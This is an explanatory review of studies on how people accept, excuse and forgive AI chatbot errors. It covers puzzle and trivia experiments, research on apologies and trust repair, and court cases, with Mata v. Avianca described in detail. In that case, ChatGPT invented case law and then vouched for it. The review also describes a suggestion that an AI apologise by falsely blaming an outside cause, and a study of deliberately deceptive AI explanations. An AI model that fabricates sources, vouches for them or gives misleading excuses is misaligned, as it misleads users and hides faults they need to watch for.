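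Participants with AI access saw seven puzzles, each next to a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could ignore the chatbot or ask it anything, and could enter any answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory. Of the 359 participants, 121 had no chatbot.

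| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Accuracy therefore rose by 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong (15 in the paper's abstract). These figures include people who never opened the chat, and participants opened it for just over half of the puzzles. Those who did followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time, so they showed some ability to tell the two apart.

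That 80% overstates the harm the chatbot did. When it was wrong, participants opened the chat on 52.8% of puzzles and followed its answer on 79.8% of those, or about 42 puzzles in every 100. But they got only about 14 fewer puzzles right per 100 than people who had no chatbot. If the wrong advice didn't affect people who rejected it or never saw it, only about a third of the wrong answers they followed replaced a right one. Participants would have got the other two-thirds wrong anyway, presumably often with the same tempting answer.

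Access to the chatbot helped slightly overall. Averaged across right and wrong advice, participants with access got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 45.8% for those without. Because the chatbot was right half the time, someone who was right 46% of the time alone and couldn't tell good advice from bad would have done slightly better by accepting all of it.

Participants' increased confidence is harder to defend. On a scale from 0 to 100, those with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 on average, and those without it at 65.3. Access to the chatbot raised confidence by about 12 points but accuracy by only 5. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than those who received fewer.

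### Surrendering to the chatbot or agreeing with it

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own thinking. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but stays in charge of it, as when using a calculator. Many psychologists divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3, which operates outside the brain and can support or replace the other two.

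In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) agree that this theory captures important dynamics but argue that it faces significant challenges in its current form. They defend a rival account called System 0.

Another limitation is that the experiments didn't measure how hard participants thought. When a participant consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender and replacing it with the right answer as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73.2% of these cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, the participant rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Someone who worked on the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrived at 10 cents and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered. The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI advice changes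 people's answers, but weaker evidence that people stop thinking.

People who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. In the first experiment, participants whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about three and a half times the average participant's odds of following a wrong answer. People who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers. The link with trust matters because Pyae's survey found almost no relationship between trusting a chatbot and double-checking it. If trust leads people to accept wrong answers, an excuse that protects trust will lead them to accept more. However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so participants may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

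### Deadlines, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, a deadline didn't make people accept more of the chatbot's wrong answers. The 485 participants had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. People with the deadline followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they saw, and people without it followed 74.6%. The deadline did make the puzzles harder, as accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot was 32.6% with the deadline and 46.9% without it.

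Some participants may have hidden an effect of the deadline by running out of time, because anyone who entered nothing counted as not following the advice. That would also explain why people with a deadline followed fewer of the chatbot's right answers, 67.4% instead of 80.3%. The deadline did make people less likely to correct the chatbot. In the combined data, people with a deadline replaced its wrong answer with the right one in 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less often than people without one.

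The third experiment tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% among the other participants. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. So they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

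Shaw and Nave tested pay and feedback only together, so either could have caused the improvement. Pay gives people a reason to do the arithmetic, and feedback lets them discover that the chatbot makes mistakes. Participants who got both still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

Effort also changed whether the chatbot improved accuracy. People with pay and feedback, who were trying hard, were right 64.2% of the time without the chatbot and 63.3% with it, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time gave them no overall advantage. The other group was right 42.4% of the time without the chatbot and 49.6% with it.

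### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Participants in the puzzle experiments had to produce an answer to score, but real users can often admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

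The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, so a language model would have little text to learn them from. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants in the first experiment could ask the model the questions live. In the later experiments, participants saw answers it had given earlier, and in the fifth, these answers appeared without anyone asking, like AI summaries above search results.

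| Experiment | Pay for accuracy | "I don't know": without AI | "I don't know": with AI | Right: without AI | Right: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live model | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, recorded answers | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, reminders about pay | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
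| 3, reminders about pay | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, advice shown unasked | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, advice shown unasked | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combines the most dramatic figures. It reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These figures are real, but no single group of participants produced all three. The first comes from experiment 1b, the second combines the unpaid groups, and the third comes from experiment 2, where "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. The pattern is still the same in every experiment, and it hardly depends on whether people asked for the advice.

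People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI's answers must have replaced some that they would have got right by themselves. Guessing at questions they would otherwise have left blank can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. A person who half remembered the colour of the uniform, for example, gave the AI's wrong answer instead of the correct one they remembered.

Paid participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know", so it made sense to answer only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. Under this scheme, the paid participants without AI in experiment 3 lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions. Those with AI answered about 76% of the questions wrong and lost about 36 cents, out of a possible 60.

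AI did not weaken the effect of pay on people's willingness to say "I don't know", as Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted it would. In experiment 3, pay raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 9 points without AI and 6 points with it. Paid participants also asked for advice less often, on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. With AI, pay raised the share of right answers by 5 to 7 points in all three experiments that tested it. Because participants got no feedback after each question, these gains suggest that pay alone explains at least part of the improvement that Shaw and Nave found.

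The researchers argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. This doesn't follow, because the participants couldn't have known how reliable the tool was. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got most of the same questions right, so someone used to those models had some reason to expect a right answer here too. In Passi and colleagues' terms, the participants did badly when graded by outcome but perhaps not by strategy. Still, their average confidence of 76 out of 100 was high for an answer about a small detail from an AI whose name they never saw.

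Some of the fall in "I don't know" answers may also come from participants who wanted to finish quickly. The researchers counted blanks and random typing as "I don't know", so a participant in a hurry might have left a blank without AI but copied the on-screen answer with it, without believing that answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who didn't believe the answer they copied would have had little reason to report such high confidence in it.

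### Fluent, long and warm answers

To study why wrong answers are so convincing, researchers have changed how answers sound while tracking whether they are correct. The 2026 study *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* had people who knew *The Lord of the Rings* read fluent or curt chats about it, with or without errors. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, participants rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information.

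Good writing made up for factual errors in the ratings, but the ratings don't show that readers believed the errors. Someone who knows the books might spot a mistake about Gandalf and still prefer the chatbot that wrote better. To find out what people believed, the researchers would need to ask them whether particular statements were true.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations also made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. In a randomised trial reported in MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), deceptive explanations from an AI increased people's belief in false information and changed beliefs more often than honest explanations did. The deception in that trial was deliberate,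 so the explanations may have been more persuasive than those a chatbot produces when it makes an ordinary mistake.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, people overlooked contradictions and missing steps in chains of AI reasoning. The study also varied the tone of the reasoning. Participants detected fewer errors when the tone was confident, and they relied on the AI just as much. People may be judging the AI as they would a human expert, who often hesitates when unsure.

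The evidence is mixed on whether friendly chatbots make people more likely to accept wrong answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that people agreed more often with a chatbot's incorrect answers when its tone was warm. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that Penn State researchers found people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it gave misinformation. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that people taking a difficult quiz were less susceptible to a chatbot's hallucinations when it was polite.

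These results may be compatible, since politeness and warmth differ. A polite chatbot might offer its answer as a suggestion, which leaves room for doubt, while a warm one might make disagreement feel rude. If so, designers who want people to question answers should pay more attention to how firmly a chatbot states them than to how pleasant it is. This explanation is a guess, which a study could test by varying warmth, politeness and certainty separately.

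In *When Should I Trust This?*, Augenstein (2026) reports an experiment in which 5,151 people judged AI answers to gardening, mathematical and medical questions. Links to sources and labels showing the AI's confidence changed people's first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever the label.

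### Errors people miss and errors they excuse

People can only excuse an error they have noticed, and in these experiments they probably didn't notice most of the errors they accepted. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each answer, before any feedback. They were about as confident on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong as on those where it was right. If many of them had spotted the error and accepted it anyway, their confidence should have been lower when the chatbot was wrong.

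Experiments with planted errors mostly apply to people who, like the student with her second reference, don't know whether what they've been given is right. They suggest that she would probably have accepted that reference even if the first had been correct, so excusing the first error may have mattered only because it didn't make her more careful.

People can miss a wrong answer even when they know enough to doubt it. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people genuine answers and answers containing minor or major hallucinations. A warning lowered people's accuracy ratings for the hallucinated answers but not for the genuine ones. The warning can't have taught them facts about the subject, so some must already have known enough to be suspicious without using that knowledge.

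Only the group with feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment had much opportunity to excuse errors. When these participants followed a wrong answer, they immediately learned that it was wrong, and most could have worked out that the chatbot had misled them. They still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they saw. This does not show that they were excusing the chatbot's errors, because the figure includes wrong answers they saw before they had caught any error, and nobody asked them what they thought had gone wrong. They may have distrusted the chatbot by the fifth puzzle and still found its answer convincing.

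### How far the results apply to everyday use

Puzzles and film trivia are unlike most of what people ask chatbots. The puzzles are designed to have a tempting wrong answer, and the film questions are designed to be ones that models can't answer. A user drafting a letter or comparing two phones will rarely meet either. The participants also answered questions that somebody else had chosen, so a wrong answer couldn't spoil their own work.

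Participants also had little chance to check the answers. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids, so they could test the chatbot's answer only by reasoning. In the bat-and-ball problem, adding up the two prices exposes the error, but people wouldn't check a reference that way. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up a film elsewhere. These experiments therefore measure whether people question an answer more than whether they would verify it if they could.

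Yazan and colleagues gave people fact-checking tools, which brought the study closer to ordinary use. People still relied on the chatbot, and whether they checked its answers depended mainly on the person, with some always checking and others never doing so. If this holds more widely, an average acceptance rate describes few users, because it combines people who catch most of the errors they could with people who catch hardly any. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though they may also have been more careful in other ways.

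Even payments of 10 or 20 cents helped in the experiments, which gives some support to the idea that people would be much more careful with a client's money or their own health. But nobody risked embarrassment or losing a job, and Marcoccia and colleagues say it is unknown whether larger stakes, or a risk to people's reputations, would close more of the gap. Work also adds pressures that the experiments lacked, such as long documents and other people waiting.

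The biggest difference from everyday use is how often the AI was wrong. It failed on about half of the puzzles and nearly all of the film questions. The researchers had to instruct GPT-4o, already an old model, to get the puzzles wrong. In the second puzzle experiment, participants who had no deadline and used the chat at least twice got 80.0% of puzzles right when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, they would get about 77% right with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, compared with 46.9% for people without one. They would do better with a chatbot than without one as long as it was right more than about 45% of the time.

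Acceptance rates might change as models improve. Ibrahim and colleagues expect overreliance to grow, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that their own result is untested for an AI that is usually right. But better models would make fewer errors, so people could accept a larger share of them and still accept fewer overall. A person who accepts 80% of the errors from a chatbot that is wrong half the time accepts 40 errors per 100 answers, compared with 5 for a person who accepts every error from a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time.

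Those errors may still cluster on particular questions. The three newer models that were often right about the other films all failed to identify the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

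## How trust changes after people notice an error

In some experiments, people who notice a machine's error give up on it faster than they would on a person. In others, they forgive the machine, especially if it seems human. A user who stops using a chatbot after one error has no need to excuse it, so it matters which response is more common and when.

### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence that people judge machines harshly for their errors comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with about 2,370 people. In the main task, participants used details from business students' applications, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves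 and saw how they had done, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model was more accurate in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task, and almost twice as large in a task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of people who had seen it outperform the human forecaster, though in one of the four studies that tested this, the difference could have been due to chance. The table shows how much confidence participants in the first study had in each forecaster, from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

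| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's errors reduced people's confidence in it by about half a point, but seeing their own, larger errors had no clear effect on their confidence in themselves.

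Losing confidence in the model may have been good calibration. Participants earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result, and using the model's forecasts would have earned them an average of $1.78 over ten forecasts. The model therefore missed that target about 82% of the time, so anyone who had expected it to be precise was right to trust it less. But participants who bet on their own forecasts instead made a mistake, because those would have earned $1.38.

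Unlike chatbot users, participants in these forecasting experiments learned the true result after every forecast, so they saw every error, and they had another forecaster to switch to. They also had to accept or reject the model's forecasts unchanged, whereas chatbot users can edit any answer or ask for another. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Being able to change answers might therefore make chatbot users more tolerant of errors, but those experiments did not involve chatbots.

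People also seem to lose more trust in AI advisers than in human experts after an error. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence* summarises two experiments in which an adviser gave accurate estimates, then made an obvious error and, in some groups, apologised. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is 0 if people ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. After the error and apology, this weight fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. If someone guesses that an object weighs 60 kg and the adviser says 80 kg, that person would move 9 kg less towards the AI's advice than before the error, and 6.8 kg less towards the human's. But people's stated confidence in the advice did not fall significantly more for the AI, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference.

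The name given to a system can affect how much people trust it after an error. In *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, about 560 people rated their trust in a system after the same mistake. The average rating was 64.68 when the researchers called it "AI" and 60.17 when they called it an "algorithm". Chatbots may therefore provoke less of the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found towards a statistical model, but this difference is too small to explain why some people forgive chatbots completely.

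### When an error seems normal

People may not look for the cause of an error if it seems normal. In *Artificial Normality*, Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) propose that this happens when a chatbot seems human. Because people expect humans to make mistakes, a minor error by a humanlike chatbot does less to disturb their sense that the situation is normal ("situational normality"). Users then make less effort to identify the cause and remain more satisfied with the service. Two experiments generally supported this sequence.

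The student who said her chatbot was having a bad day gave the error a cause, so her excuse doesn't quite fit this account. "Everyone makes mistakes" fits better, because it implies that the error needs no explanation. Users who never ask why an error happened also don't consider whether it will happen again.

The evidence for this sequence is mixed. *Is It Me, or Is It You?* (Hildebrandt, Brendel and Dennis, 2024), by three of the same researchers, tested a similar idea in two online experiments with 252 people. A chatbot that seems human might keep users satisfied after an error because of what they think caused the error, or because they want social interaction. The results supported the social explanation.

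Other experiments also found that people react less harshly to errors when a chatbot seems human. In *Can you imagine?*, Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025) found that hallucinations reduced satisfaction less when people perceived the chatbot as more human. *Anger Against the Algorithm?* (2024), an experiment with 210 people, found that perceived humanness reduced anger and frustration after an error and made the AI seem more reliable. The effect on perceived reliability is the most worrying for calibration, because a human name or a picture of a face doesn't make a chatbot's answers more accurate.

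Satisfaction is weaker evidence, since a customer can be happy with a chatbot and still phone the company to confirm its answer. Even so, Brendel and colleagues recommend humanlike design particularly for chatbots that run on language models, because these are more likely to make errors. This may keep customers satisfied, but it would discourage them from looking for the cause of an error when they use the chatbots that most need checking.

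Humanlike design can also backfire. The American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) describes an experiment in which 419 angry participants took a problem to a simulated chatbot. They rated the company lower if the chatbot was humanlike and failed to solve the problem, but the type of chatbot made no difference to ratings when it succeeded. A further experiment with 192 people traced the effect to higher expectations of the humanlike chatbot.

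The customers' anger may explain the conflict better than the size of the failure. Indiana University's *Tolerance for Error in Human-Like AI* reports that people were more lenient towards humanlike AI when it misheard or mistyped something, although they may also have felt freer to show frustration with it. Size might matter here, because a typing error is easy to see as human and is a smaller failure than leaving an angry customer's problem unsolved. But Bernhard and colleagues found that people also reacted less harshly to hallucinations, which are hardly minor, when the AI seemed human.

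### Apologies and blame

Ashktorab and colleagues also used their scripted conversations with the fictional user Alice to compare three kinds of apology:

- A rote apology says "I'm sorry" and moves on to the correction.
- An explanatory apology also gives a cause for the error.
- An empathic apology describes the trouble the error may have caused.

The 162 participants saw the apologies in pairs and chose the one they preferred. Overall, they liked explanatory apologies best and rote ones least. They preferred empathic apologies when the chatbot had steered Alice towards nursing or teaching because she was female. They had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented an article.

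In the explanatory apology for the invented article, the chatbot says that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time, and then it offers another article. The same problem could affect the new article, so the explanation is also a reason to look it up. But Alice, who has just found that the first article doesn't exist, replies, "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!" The researchers wrote the same reply into every conversation and made the second article real, so they weren't testing whether people would check it. A user in Alice's position couldn't have known that it was real.

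People may like an explanation without trusting the chatbot more. About half of the participants who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation, while 12% of those who rejected one said it made excuses or shifted the blame. In the experiment that compared the words "AI" and "algorithm", an explanation after the mistake made no measurable difference to trust.

Explanations may affect behaviour more than they affect stated trust. TU Dortmund describes an experiment in which 261 people used conversational AI agents that failed and then tried to restore trust. Humanlike responses and explanations of the AI's behaviour restored stated trust about equally, but significantly more people continued using the agents that gave explanations. Those people may have learned from the explanations when to be careful, so continued use is not the same as overreliance.

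The evidence is mixed on whether an AI should take the blame for its errors. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, tested apologies with 512 people and found that trust recovered more when an AI doctor blamed itself. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a study of 37 people, agents that accepted blame seemed more intelligent and likeable than those that blamed others. But in the weight-estimation experiment that OwnYourAI describes, blaming an outside cause restored more reliance on the AI than blaming the AI itself, and a simple apology did not significantly help.

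How human the AI seems may explain the disagreement. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* had 193 people take advice from an AI agent in a five-round investment game, and varied both how human the agent seemed and what it blamed when it apologised. As Ashktorab and colleagues summarise the result, humanlike agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, while machinelike agents did better by blaming something else. This may be because people expect a machine's failures to recur more than a person's, so a machine that admits a weakness seems likely to fail again.

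In the weight-estimation task, the AI's apologies attributed errors either to image features it did not yet support or to a lack of similar images in the information fed into it. Neither explanation gave people much reason to rely on the AI for similar images, because both problems would last until somebody changed the system. According to OwnYourAI, the researchers suggest that falsely blaming an outside cause might be acceptable in some situations, for example to keep users of a navigation aid calm. Such an apology could restore reliance while hiding the fault that users need to watch for.

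### Whether restored trust is deserved

In Sen and Lee's experiment, people trusted the chatbot Drew more when it corrected its own false health claim than when an "expert" chatbot or a web page corrected it, though all three corrections worked about equally well. They also rated Drew's expertise higher after its own correction (5.52 out of 7) than after one from the expert chatbot (4.72) or the web page (4.78), even though the original claim was equally false in every group. The published statistics imply that these comparisons cover 102 of the 120 participants.

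Participants explained the same error very differently. One person who saw Drew correct itself wrote that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", which suggests they thought the cause of the error was gone. Another, who had seen the expert correct Drew, thought Drew had been friendly "to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me". Neither had evidence for their explanation, and Drew corrected itself only because the researchers had scripted it to.

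Some extra trust in a chatbot that corrects itself may still be reasonable, because fewer errors reach the user. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 out of 100 answers wrong and corrects 6 of these without being asked. The user is left with 4 wrong answers instead of 10. But if it also replaces 5 of its 90 right answers with wrong ones, the user ends up with 9 wrong answers, hardly better than before. The chatbot may seem as honest when it makes these bad corrections as when it makes good ones.

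An apology gives much less reason for trust when the user has already found the error. If the same user checks 20 answers chosen at random, they will find about 2 errors. However well the chatbot apologises, about 8 of the 80 unchecked answers will still be wrong, the same 10% as before. Ashktorab and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology, which includes a commitment to reform. A chatbot can write that it will do better, but writing this doesn't give it the knowledge it lacks.

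Sen and Lee cite research on robots that suggests people can tell promises from actual improvement. After repeated failures, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust, but evidence that the robot had improved raised trust above its original level. This would be good calibration if the improvement was real. Sen and Lee's own experiment included only one error and one correction, so it can't show whether people would keep forgiving Drew.

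Sen and Lee also advise designers to build rapport with users before an error happens. In the self-correction group, people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their false belief more (a correlation of 0.38). But the same closeness can make errors more dangerous. Sen and Lee cite earlier work in which social connection made people more susceptible to a chatbot's misinformation.

### Early errors and later recovery

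Most of these experiments measured trust soon after a single error. *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, tracked trust over three tasks. In a laboratory in Graz, 18 people operated a machine that mixed coloured water, with instructions from an AI assistant. They wore augmented-reality headsets, which display text and markers over the wearer's view. The assistant gave wrong instructions for 3 of the 16 steps in the first task and correct ones for all 34 steps in the other two. The headset also showed a correct manual beside the chat window, open at the relevant page.

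Trust fell after the first task and then stabilised. For someone who asked about every step, the assistant's overall accuracy was 81% after the first task, 91% after the second and 94% after the third, so trust based on this record would have risen after the second and third tasks. Participants may have given too much weight to the early errors, or may not have known that the later instructions were all correct.

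In an earlier study, 18 other people used the same assistant without planted errors. Their trust hardly changed, averaging 3.51 out of 5 after the first task and 3.56 after the third. Trust after the first task was significantly lower in the group that received wrong instructions. This suggests that the errors reduced trust, but the studies took place several months apart, and the researchers didn't assign people to them at random.

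In the error study, people who trusted the assistant more followed more of the wrong instructions, performed worse and spent less time looking at the manual. Trust may have discouraged checking, even though checking required only a glance to one side. But the analysis of errors used trust measured after the first task. People who missed the errors had no reason to trust the assistant less, so missing errors could have kept trust high, rather than high trust causing people to miss errors. In the earlier study, when the assistant was accurate, trust was not significantly related to time spent on the manual, though 18 people are too few to rule out a relationship.

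Trust recovered more clearly in the study *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot* (Følstad, Law and van As, 2024). After the chatbot failed at one task and succeeded at another, people's trust in it for the task at hand recovered, as did their mood. The order of failure and success still had a marked effect on their overall trust. People may therefore be ready to rely on a chatbot again while still remembering its earlier failure.

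A later success is good evidence only if the user knows it was a success. Customers can usually tell whether a chatbot has dealt with their request. The student's second reference looked correct as soon as it appeared, but she would have had to search the catalogue to know whether it was. If her trust recovered before she checked, it was because of an answer that might also have been wrong.

### What might reconcile the findings

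The kind of error affects how much people trust the next answer. Participants in a study by Ashktorab and colleagues said they would be more willing to trust a chatbot to be right next time after a wrong reservation time than after an invented article or a biased suggestion about careers. The type of task matters too. In the experiments OwnYourAI describes, reliance on the AI fell further for estimates of weight than for ratings of attractiveness. People may expect machines to be good at measuring things but see a strange rating of someone's looks as a matter of taste.

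Stakes are a plausible explanation, but in the best direct test among these studies, Følstad and colleagues varied how critical the customer's task was and found no difference in people's reactions after the interaction. This doesn't rule out an effect when people's own money or health is at risk, since participants in an experiment have little to lose.

Researchers have tested humanlike cues more than any other factor. These cues seem to increase trust when an error looks like an ordinary human slip, and to reduce it when they raise expectations that the chatbot then fails to meet. Trust may also depend on whether people think the machine can learn. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review of research on AI in medicine, cites two studies in which patients thought that humans could learn from their mistakes but AI could not, which made trust in AI harder to repair.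 Drew's self-correction gave at least one participant the impression that it could learn from its mistakes.

None of these experiments varied whether people could switch to an alternative. Dietvorst and colleagues let everyone choose another forecaster, and many did. In the focus groups on forgiveness, people forgave technology more easily when they had no alternative. Together, these findings suggest that people forgive errors more easily when switching is harder, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

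To tell whether excuses protect trust, researchers also need to know what people thought caused the error. The table shows what researchers recorded about this in the most relevant studies, and whether they observed what people did next.

| Study | What it recorded about the cause | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Brendel and colleagues | How much people tried to identify it | Rated their satisfaction |
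| Ashktorab and colleagues | Causes people mentioned in comments | Rated imagined errors |
| Sen and Lee | Explanations in some comments | Rated trust and belief |
| OwnYourAI | The cause the adviser gave, not what people believed | Used or ignored later advice |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Nothing | Chose a forecaster |
| Rejc | Nothing | Followed or caught wrong instructions |

The comments that Ashktorab and colleagues collected come closest to testing the excuse. When the reservation time was wrong, some participants blamed the user's input or missing information, which a user can correct. When the career advice was biased, 12% of comments blamed the programming and 9% blamed the training data, neither of which a user can change. People trusted the next answer more after the wrong time than after the biased advice, as Weiner's theory would predict if they saw the cause of the wrong time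 as less lasting. But a wrong time is also less offensive than a sexist suggestion, and the researchers did not report whether the people who blamed a temporary cause were the ones who kept their trust.

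## Court and workplace cases of unchecked output

Judges ask people why they accepted a wrong answer, which experimenters rarely do, and people must reply on the record, sometimes under oath. The best-documented replies come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which two lawyers relied on invented court decisions for weeks after their opponents reported being unable to find them.

### Mata v. Avianca

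Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the two-year time limit. He had always worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases.

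Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) recounts that he assumed it was "like a super search engine". His first prompt told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the limitations period, and its answer supported that position without citing any cases. When he asked for case law, and then for more cases, it made them up. This belief about the tool helps explain why he was not suspicious, since someone who thinks a tool retrieves documents will expect it to retrieve the wrong ones sometimes, but not to write new ones.

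Schwartz could not file the brief himself because he was not admitted to that court. Peter LoDuca, his colleague of more than 25 years, signed it under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for "flow" and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases. Language models rarely make mistakes in flow or grammar, so his review was very unlikely to find a problem.

| Date in 2023 | Warning | What the lawyers did |
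|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases | Schwartz read this, LoDuca did not, and neither withdrew the brief |
| 11–12 April | Castel ordered LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions | LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation |
| By 25 April | Schwartz could not find one of the nine and had only excerpts of the invented ones | LoDuca swore to an affidavit that enclosed the excerpts |
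| 4 May | Castel ordered LoDuca to show why he should not face sanctions | On 25 May, Schwartz admitted that ChatGPT had supplied the cases |

At a hearing in June, Schwartz described his reaction to the first warning: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." He had also searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and not found it, though Castel could not tell whether that search came before or after the first brief. In each explanation, Schwartz blamed the search instead of ChatGPT. The first was especially weak because ChatGPT's citation placed *Varghese* in the Federal Reporter, a series of published decisions. Schwartz had found two of ChatGPT's other cases in his firm's research service, so he may have taken the missing ones for gaps in the service.

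Reading the excerpt should have raised doubts too. It begins with a claim over one man's death, then turns to a different man, whom the airline had denied boarding. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The court that supposedly decided the case confirmed that it had no such ruling.

Schwartz gave two accounts of asking ChatGPT about *Varghese*. In May, he told Judge Castel that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content" and attached undated screenshots in which he asked, "Is Varghese a real case". This suggested that he had tried to check the case before relying on it, though only by asking ChatGPT. In June, he wrote that he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected the case was fake and was testing ChatGPT, and that its assurance confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the conflict between the accounts as evidence of bad faith.

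Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after the first warning. He also rejected Schwartz's claim that he could not imagine until May that ChatGPT had invented several cases. Schwartz's account of his thoughts in March therefore calls for some caution, since by June it suited him to appear naive rather than dishonest.

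### A prosecutor's citation in England

In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, recorded the reasons for continuing to prosecute a child. The prosecutor referred three times to a 2024 case, *R v J*, that does not exist. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision to prosecute six days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The child's lawyers discovered that the case did not exist after the CPS sent them the record in October.

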